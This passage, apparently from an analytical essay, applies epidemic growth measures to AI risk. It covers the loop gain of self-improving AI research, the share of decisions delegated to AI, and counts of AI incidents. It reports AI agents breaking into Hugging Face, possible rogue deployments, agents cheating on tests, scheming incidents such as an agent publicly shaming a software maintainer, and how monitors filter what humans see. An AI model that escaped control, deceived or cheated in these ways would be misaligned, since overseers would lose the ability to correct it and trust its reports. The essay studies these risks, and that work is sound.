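dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises and k is a constant. The r here is an exponent, and has nothing to do with the growth rate r of an epidemic.

Suppose A doubles in the first year. With an exponent of 1, it doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With an exponent of 2, the second doubling takes six months and the third takes three, and A reaches infinity at the end of the second year. With an exponent of 0.5, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Researchers use the equation for the period before growth reaches some limit.

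During that period the delay argument would give too low an answer, because old data understate the growth rate. With the exponent of 2, an observer whose data are six months old would see a third of the true value after 21 months. From her data, she would estimate that the true value was only about twice what she saw.

### A loop made of three links

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replace the single exponent with several quantities that AI companies could measure. They draw AI research as a directed graph, in which each point is a quantity with arrows to the quantities it helps produce. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. A feedback loop is a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

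In the core loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same capability. Past discoveries also affect how hard it is to make new ones. In industries from farming to chipmaking, each percentage gain has been harder to find than the last, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

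Acceleration sustains itself if the growth rate keeps rising while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that this happens when the product of three numbers is above 1. That product is the loop gain, G:

G = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability.

The return to research, G, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make. If G is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding researchers or computers.

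Unlike capability trends, the loop gain G does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If Epoch AI doubled every score on its capability index, each point would add half as much research effort, but each gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, so G would stay the same.

### Working the calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research 1. They also estimate, from Epoch's data on models and computing power, that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Tripling efficiency in a year would then add about 7 points, roughly half of the index's annual growth.

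With these values, G reaches 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, so G is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

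Suppose researchers improve efficiency by 1%. Capability rises by 0.065 points, research effort rises by 0.56%, and efficiency eventually rises by another 0.56%. The next round adds 0.32%, the one after that 0.18%, and the total approaches 2.3%. The formula for this total is 1 / (1 − G), the same one that gave the average size of an outbreak with R below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening. They cite Anthropic's report that the code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, versus 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

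The conclusion that G is below 1 is fragile. The table shows G recalculated with one assumption changed at a time, mostly using figures that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Assumption | Loop gain G |
|---|---|
| Published calibration | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 0.47 |
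| Efficiency grows 10 times a year | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 1.13 |

The lower values are at least as plausible as the published one. A twofold gain is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Researchers' pay makes up roughly a third of the cost of developing models. Most of the rest is computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when staff work faster.

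The values above 1 are more plausible than they look. Tenfold growth in efficiency is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training, though research effort may have been growing faster too, which would lower the return. The 9% in the last row is an average over more than a year. If most of the gain came recently, the latest models could already be near or above the threshold even though the average is below it.

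Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects how well a better model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. For the result to reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running models, and none has published its share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long because it can't exceed 100%.

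In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, a caution the table supports.

### How strong is the loop now?

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI improves AI but expects losses at every step. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that automated research works best on one measurement at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns, because copies of similar models propose similar ideas and wait for the same few people to direct them. People will also keep competing for computing power.

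Simple arithmetic supports him. If agents did 90% of a project instantly, the remaining 10% would still limit the speed-up to tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the algorithms themselves. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one, the total cost can't fall below half its original level. Progress would come in a spurt, with G above 1 at first and below 1 once the easy improvements ran out.

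Lambert argues that the loop gain is low but doesn't estimate it. His prediction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is also hard to test, because the recent trend is already linear on Epoch's index and exponential on METR's time horizon.

Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an acceleration. If he means loop gain, his estimate implies a current gain between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the table's value for staff who account for only a third of research effort.

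Anthropic has more data than outside critics, but it also has a stake in the answer. It found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. A loop with a gain (G) of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress, so this finding suggests that G is below 0.5 or that the effects had not yet fully appeared. The finding is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, because the index doesn't separate acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by extra staff and chips.

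On balance, the evidence fits a loop gain well below 1 better than a gain close to 1. The evidence is mostly self-reported, and it describes the average of the past year or two better than it describes the latest models.

### A large speed-up below the threshold

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, has pointed out that automating AI research would speed up progress even if the acceleration didn't sustain itself. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much, assuming computing power keeps growing at a constant rate.

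Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect this company to discover much less. If so, they should also expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to discover much more. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but it can't establish the size of the speed-up, because a shortage of experiments could hold back a large workforce more than a small one.

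In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a constant gain G below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of capability growth by 1 / (1 − G), if the number of people and the amount of computing power keep growing as before. A gain of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 by ten. Ord points out that at ten times the pace, a year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade, with many of the dangers of an explosion.

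An epidemic below its threshold dies out unless new cases arrive from outside. AI research below its threshold resembles an outbreak in a country where a growing number of infected travellers arrive every day, because companies keep adding researchers and chips, and the feedback loop multiplies what they add.

The threshold, a loop gain of 1, is therefore a poor alarm. A company could be making progress ten times as fast as before while its gain was still 0.9. The crossing itself would also be hard to notice. One improvement and the four rounds of further improvements that follow from it add up to 4.1 times the original with a gain of 0.9, 5 times with a gain of 1, and 6.1 times with a gain of 1.1. If each round takes six months, two years of noisy data might not distinguish these cases, although the total eventually levels off in the first and grows without limit in the others. An alarm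 set at a measured speed-up, such as twice the earlier pace, would be easier to check and would go off sooner.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model with an explicit reproduction number for AI research, R, which compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In his basic model, adding researchers speeds up progress without changing whether R is above 1, so rapid progress alone is no evidence that the threshold is near. In one of his simulations, R stays below 1 throughout, but feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. The simulation uses assumed values because nobody has measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research becomes harder.

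Burtsev also shows that measuring each company separately could miss that the companies together have crossed the threshold. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 further improvements there and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, 0.5 at its rival. Each company's R on its own is 0.6, below the threshold of 1, but R for the pair is 1.1.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

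In an epidemic, R doesn't determine the growth rate without a generation time, and the same is true of AI research. In Burtsev's model, when research is fast enough for the wait for the next model to be the main delay, the effect of an extra improvement grows at a rate close to

ln R / generation time.

This is the formula for an epidemic in which every case takes the same amount of time to infect others. With an R of 1.5 and a generation time of six months, the effect of the improvement doubles about every 10 months at the fastest. With a generation time of one month, it doubles in less than two months.

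Ord's analysis centres on generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish one improvement before that improvement can help with the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year, so capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds. It can do so only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

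Ord illustrates this with a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If making a new chip always took at least three months, however, computer speeds would double every three months after the first few doublings. Growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before.

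Ord considers a course like this plausible for AI research as a whole. Progress would accelerate as automation shortened the loop, then grow exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off. The delay argument would work best in the exponential phase, when the growth rate was high but steady. It would underestimate AI's progress while the growth rate was rising and overestimate it while progress was levelling off.

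How short the loop could get depends on what is being improved. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that probably brings only limited gains while the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. These could be easier to measure than loop gain, since a company knows when it began and finished training each model. The company would still have to decide what counts as one cycle of the loop.

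He also argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because a gain above 1 may fall as research gets harder, and a gain below 1 may rise as AI takes over more of the work. Even a company that knew its loop gain exactly would know only whether the loop was self-sustaining at the time.

### Control above and below the threshold

Nuclear engineers routinely raise a reactor's power by taking it very slightly above the critical threshold. They can stop the rise in time because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which makes the average generation long enough for control rods to work. Without those late neutrons, the power could multiply many times before a rod moved. In principle, people could also control a research loop above its threshold if each generation of models took months and they tested every new model before letting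 it work on the next.

Developers could also lose control of AI below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the published calibration would put loop gain at little more than half that threshold. The attack depended on what the agents could already do and on the safeguards around them. An AI system could escape its developer's control without improving at all.

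Still, the loop affects how much time people have to respond. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that initially adequate safeguards could quickly become insufficient, even if capability rises without sudden jumps.

Human review connects loop gain to control more directly. In Burtsev's model, R depends partly on what fraction of the potential gains from AI research survives testing and reaches the next system. Overworked reviewers reduce that fraction, so a company in a hurry has a reason to do without them, which would raise its loop gain but reduce its control. The company could also raise loop gain by giving its reviewers better tools. Two companies could therefore report the same increase in loop gain, even if one had dismissed its reviewers and the other had helped them work twice as fast.

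## The share of decisions delegated to AI

A company may have sensible reasons to replace its human reviewers with AI, such as speeding up its research. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of whole societies through many such steps, even if no AI system ever sought power. On this view, the natural quantity to track is the delegated decision share, the fraction of decisions in a domain that AI systems make or lead.

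Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. Employers need workers, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers willing to follow orders. Even a harmful ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that believe in it.

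If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries whose governments live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to treat their citizens worse, although Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. But Norway still needs people to staff its courts and police, and in this scenario AI would replace many of them too.

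The loss of control could be hard to notice. In "relative disempowerment", people may grow richer and keep their votes while the important decisions move to AI systems, so national income and crime figures might improve. It might be too late to reverse the process by the time it reaches "absolute disempowerment", when people can no longer afford basics such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

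### Does delegation cause more delegation?

The share of decisions delegated to AI is a growth variable only if delegation now causes more delegation later. If each firm is responding separately to the same cheaper and better models, the rise in delegation is common-source spread.

Competition could spread delegation from one firm to another. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers in seconds may take business from a rival whose managers need a day, and the rival then has to delegate too or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure between states. They also describe network effects in culture, where a person who avoids AI misses out on more as more conversation and entertainment passes through it. In all these cases, the pressure to delegate grows with the number who already have.

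Lost skills can also increase delegation. If firms and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the skills for it, and the shortage of skilled people then makes AI harder to avoid. Expectation alone can start this loop while the delegated share is still close to zero. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its customers. About two-thirds had cut hiring because of AI, although ten had increased it. Five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI.

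Anthropic provides the clearest example of one delegated task leading to another. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as the company's model, Claude, writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. Anthropic's agents still spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which creates pressure to delegate more.

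Delegation in one domain can also encourage it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits lobbying for laws that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can flow in either direction: governments and public opinion have pushed back against some industries, but the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape policy and public attitudes for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, while the state would depend less on them. Delegation could therefore keep growing across several domains together even if it could not in any one of them alone, as with the two companies in Burtsev's model of AI research.

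These mechanisms make self-driven growth plausible, especially in competitive markets, but the argument includes no estimate of their strength. Researchers could try to estimate it by comparing firms that have access to the same models but face different rivals. If delegation spreads through competition, firms whose rivals delegate heavily should later delegate more.

The share can also fall. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 found that the collaborative share of chats on the company's own website had risen to just over half. Automation was more common in companies' use of Claude through its programming interface. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of that use followed automation patterns, often with the whole task delegated.

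### Who can decide without whom

A count of decisions leaves out who could have blocked them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of humans and AI systems in them.

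A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates the measures. Any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| Members | AI share of seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
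| 3 people, 2 AIs | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |

In a five-member committee that decides by majority, people can form ten different three-member majorities if no member is an AI. Replacing one person with an AI removes six of them. The third replacement removes the last one and lets the AI members decide without people. The AI share of seats rises by 20 points with each replacement, so it does not reflect the size of the first loss or the shift in control at the third.

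Moon and Boudreaux call the entry of AI members "AI enfranchisement", one of three pathways by which people lose influence. Another is human disenfranchisement. If two people left a five-person committee and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could decide, so the minimal coalition would shrink from three people to two without any AI joining.

The remaining pathway, agenda control, is the hardest to detect. Suppose five people vote on three building bids that an AI system has selected from twenty. All ten minimal coalitions consist only of people, so the three measures indicate full human control of the vote, although the voters never saw the other seventeen bids. To detect the AI system's influence, an analyst would have to treat the shortlisting as a separate decision, in which the AI system is decisive by itself.

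The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee would reach this state once three AI members always voted the same way, as copies of one model might, because the two people could then never change the outcome. So the end state can arrive when AI holds only 60% of the seats.

A single minimal coalition doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control. If a committee of five people requires unanimity, its only minimal coalition is all five members, and each of them has a veto. The measure of who is in the coalition therefore matters most. All of the measures require knowing who takes part in a decision and what rule they follow, which is easy for a committee but much harder for a market or a public debate.

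Moon and Boudreaux give the delegated share a threshold with a clear meaning, which it had lacked, but they do not give it a growth rate. Estimating one would first require organisations to track the human membership of decisive coalitions over time, as they recommend.

### Measuring the growth of a share

A share can't go above 100%, so it can't keep doubling. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A rise from 1% to 26% in 26 weeks means the share doubled every five and a half weeks. At that rate, it would reach 104% after another 11 weeks.

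The usual solution is to measure growth in odds. If p is the delegated share, the odds are p / (1 − p), or the number of delegated decisions for each one that people keep. The odds are 1 at a share of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, with no upper limit. If the share follows the standard S-shaped curve,

dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p),

then the odds grow exponentially at the rate r. The product p × (1 − p) is what we would expect if those who have delegated influence those who have not. But many processes produce an S-shaped curve, so finding one would not prove that delegation spreads this way.

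At Anthropic, the odds rose from about 0.01 to 0.35 in six months, doubling about every five weeks. The true doubling time could be shorter, because the company said only that the February share was below 1%. If the share was 0.1%, the odds doubled about every three weeks.

The use of AI by American firms is growing far more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, based on an unchanged question in a US Census Bureau survey. The odds that a firm uses AI rose from 0.22 to 0.28, a rate that would double them about every 22 months. Because the published shares are rounded, the doubling time could be anywhere from 18 to 30 months even if the survey is exactly right.

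A third measure is the share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote. It rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. If we take the first figure as 3%, the odds that Claude wrote a given piece of merged code doubled about every nine weeks.

| Measure | Change in share | Period | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | under 1% to 26% | 6 months | 5 weeks or less |
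| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | about 3% to 80% | 15 months | about 9 weeks |
| American firms that use AI | 18% to 22% | 8 months | about 22 months |

The delay argument also applies to the odds. With a five-week lag and Anthropic's rate, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of 41%. For American firms, the same lag would hide only about half a percentage point. Near the top of the curve, the human share is the better one to watch because its relative change is larger. At Anthropic's rate, a reported share of 90% would mean a true share of 95%, so the share left to people would have halved, from 10% to 5%.

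All of this assumes a steady growth rate, and two observations can't show whether a rate is steady.

### What the shares count

The three shares measure different things. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody needs to be involved, and Anthropic found no work at that level.

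The 26% is therefore a share of work under human supervision, not of decisions that people have given up. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers still use its models mainly as assistants. (Whether AI-led research speeds up progress is a separate matter.)

The cut-off between levels also makes the growth rate hard to interpret. More than 90% of the work was already at level 3 or above in August, so a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. If the tasks' automation scores follow a bell curve, and the curve moves up as far in the next six months as it did in the last six, the share at level 4 or above will reach about 85%. If the odds of a task being at level 4 or above grow steadily instead, the share will reach 92%. Neither figure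 is a reliable forecast, and we can't tell from the data which curve to use.

Another weakness is that Claude did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels of AI contribution. A bias shared by both copies could shift the result in either direction. A constant bias would affect the growth rate less than the estimated share, but nobody outside the company has shown that the bias is constant.

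The Census figure has a simpler definition and covers far more of the economy, but it counts firms rather than decisions. A firm that drafts an occasional advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets AI set all its prices. The share of firms using AI could stay at 22% while the number of decisions they delegate grows tenfold.

Anthropic develops the model it is measuring and has unusually strong reasons to use it, so its five-week doubling time is weak evidence about other employers. Delegation could also be growing rapidly inside the firms that adopted AI early without this being visible in the 22-month figure. No single growth rate fits both cases, and averaging the two figures would not give an accurate rate for either.

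### Delegation that leaves people in charge

Even an accurate share could be a misleading measure of how much control people have lost. The essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered. An engineer who chooses what a program should do, and can tell whether it does, may have more control over the result than when she typed every line. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, but list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects similar indicators, which have the same problem.

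In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests indicators that come closer to measuring control. He would track how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. He focuses on the trend because each act of delegation may make sense by itself.

Anthropic has published something close to an override rate. Its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, while Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. The two measures aren't independent, because a session counts as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Staff seem to be intervening less because Claude makes fewer mistakes, but if they stopped checking its work, the override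 rate would also fall and the success rate would probably rise.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a test that could separate these explanations. Testers would slip in decisions that a human overseer ought to reject, and count how many the overseer approved. For example, two banks might each have AI make every lending decision and a person sign it off. If testers plant ten bad loans at each, and staff catch nine at one bank but only one at the other, the banks have the same delegated share but very different amounts of control. A reader commented on the essay that people may notice a problem and still not act, for instance because they fear liability. As with the monitoring of agents, the test should therefore also check whether anyone stops the decision in time.

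Anthropic's monitoring figures show that people see very little of its agents' work. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents. An automated monitor checked actions before they took effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People couldn't read everything, so this may be the best available arrangement. Still, the monitoring system determines which cases they see, which is a form of agenda control.

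### Taking a decision back

People have not lost control of a decision that they could easily take back from AI tomorrow, even if AI makes it every time. Revocability, meaning whether and how easily people could take a decision back, connects the delegated share to loss of control.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why delegation might become irreversible. AI systems that were fully in charge would have to agree to return power. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And once AI was part of many decision-making structures, removing it would be costly and complicated. The first reason applies only once AI is fully in charge, but the other two could make delegation hard to reverse while people were still formally in charge.

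There are early signs that people are losing skills. Business Today reports that the junior share of technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, which would eventually leave fewer people who have done the work themselves. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. At a law firm in Anthropic's customer interviews, junior lawyers were getting less practice because AI wrote some first drafts, so the firm had junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together. Delegation therefore doesn't have to destroy skills if an employer is willing to spend staff time on keeping them.

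A theoretical model described by MIT extends the concern to a community's shared knowledge. In the model, very accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn, though their learning maintains that knowledge. The outcome depends on whether shared knowledge stays above a critical level. The model illustrates how a gradual change could become hard to reverse, but it is not evidence that any real community is near the threshold.

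Revocability can keep falling after the delegated share has stopped rising. An employer with 100 people who know how to make a certain decision might hand every such decision to AI, stop hiring, and lose 10% of those people each year. After ten years, only 35 would be left. The delegated share would have stayed at 100% throughout, so it wouldn't reflect how much harder the decision had become to take back.

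Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and Boudreaux is developing "agency audits" to estimate how new models would affect that ability. These measurements are still planned, so there is no trend to report yet. HeadTopics also links to a report that American banks are preparing continuity plans in case they have to cut off their AI agents, and such plans can be tested.

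The most direct test would be a drill. An organisation could switch off its AI for a day, as hospitals test their backup generators, and record how many mistakes people made and how long they needed to get back to normal output. It could then compare that recovery time with how long it can survive an interruption. If a payments company can survive two days without processing transactions and its staff need one day to take over, it can revoke the delegation to AI. If the recovery time rises to three days, it can't do so without serious damage. Repeating the drill every year would show how fast the margin between the two times was shrinking.

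A drill at one company wouldn't measure the effect of competition. A firm that permanently took its decisions back from AI might lose customers to rivals that didn't, even if its staff remembered how to do everything. It would probably lose more customers as more rivals delegated, so a decision could become harder for one firm to reverse because of what other firms did. Laws requiring all firms to keep people in charge would reduce the problem, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profit firms give up under such rules, the stronger the incentive to get around them.

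## Counts of reported incidents and the delays before discovery

A drill can show whether people could take control back from AI, while incident reports record cases in which people lost some control, if only for a few minutes. Health agencies use reports of individual cases to estimate how fast an epidemic is growing, and AI incident reports might seem to allow the same calculation.

The most detailed public count is in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It covers real cases of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's users or developers intend, and related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. The evidence came from posts on X in which people shared a screenshot or a link to a conversation with an AI system. Keyword searches found 3.4 million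 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded about 95% of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After duplicates were merged, 698 incidents had a score of 5 or more.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, or one doubling every 52 days. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more posting about the subject doesn't fully explain the increase.

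That growth rate did not last. At one doubling every 52 days, the count would have reached about 2,000 in July 2026. The centre now runs an observatory that continues the count, and IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July and fewer in June. The observatory may count somewhat differently from the original study, but only a drastic change of method would explain a sixfold gap.

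Most of the 698 incidents were minor. The lowest qualifying score was 5, and 516 incidents received it, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. One incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its proposed change. People could usually repair the damage, though Google's Antigravity coding tool wiped a user's entire drive after he asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence may explain the most harmful cases better than scheming does.

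METR collected its incidents for a different purpose. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that these agents plausibly had a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment" and could plausibly have done so. In a rogue deployment, a group of agents keeps working without anyone at the company knowing. The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

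METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, of which 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and only two from the companies that took part. METR chose the 18 because they seemed the most interesting, and it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from the system cards Anthropic publishes about new models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show whether Claude misbehaves more often than OpenAI's models. The 44 incidents are useful as examples, but they can't be used to calculate a rate or a trend.

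The older incident databases rely mainly on news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that articles about the same event are grouped into one entry. A single entry can therefore cover many cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for example, covers the centre's whole study of nearly 700 cases. The AI Incident Database also draws heavily on news, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it held only a small fraction of their incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how AI models sort that database's reports into standard categories, which makes them easier to compare but doesn't add missing cases.

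### Four ways for a count to rise

The number of reports is the product of four factors:

reports = agent activity × misbehaviour per unit of activity × chance that someone notices × chance that someone who notices reports it.

If agents do 50% more work and misbehave as often per task as before, the number of incidents rises by 50%. If people also become 50% more likely to notice misbehaviour, and those who notice become 50% more likely to report it, the number of reports rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

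The centre's 4.9-fold increase could likewise have come from a 70% rise in each of the same three factors, since 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 is about 4.9. Those would be large rises for four months, but not absurd, given that several new models built for agent work came out during the study, as did OpenClaw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use of agents, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave could all have contributed, and that their method can't separate them.

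Reporting also depends on who uses AI. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the observatory's cases in 2026. Many other users might not recognise a similar incident, and confidentiality rules may prevent employees from sharing one. The observatory's total of more than 1,600 incidents for the year is therefore almost certainly too low. The share of incidents that it misses may also be changing, which is a more serious problem for estimating growth.

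Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates add. The centre's count grew by about 1.3% a day. To find the growth in misbehaviour per task, we would have to subtract the combined growth rate of the other three factors, and any error in that rate would cause an equally large error in the result. If the three together grew by 1% a day, misbehaviour per task rose by about 0.3% a day, but if they grew by 1.6%, it fell by about 0.3% a day.

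Incidents also differ from infections in a way that better data wouldn't change, because one infection causes others, while an agent that deletes a user's files doesn't normally make another agent do the same. Incidents increase as more people use agents, much as cases from a contaminated well increase as more people drink from it. Reports can lead to further reports, since somebody who reads about a misbehaving agent may recognise and post a case of their own, but this doesn't increase the number of incidents that occur.

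### Checking a fixed sample

AI companies can measure the first factor, because they know how much work their agents do. Anthropic has published something close to the second. Its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' actions in August 2026, whether or not users noticed anything. But that figure covers only one company, and a stricter monitor would have blocked more. Testers could measure the third factor by planting incidents and counting how many people notice, as in the example of the two banks. The centre's 1.7-fold rise in posts is a rough guide to the fourth, though people would also post more if there were more incidents.

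A company could remove most of this uncertainty by picking the same number of agent sessions at random each month and having the same monitor check them all. Nobody would have to notice an incident or post about it for it to be counted. Health officials do something similar when they test randomly chosen households whether or not anyone feels ill. The company could then estimate its total number of incidents by multiplying the rate in the sample by its total number of sessions.

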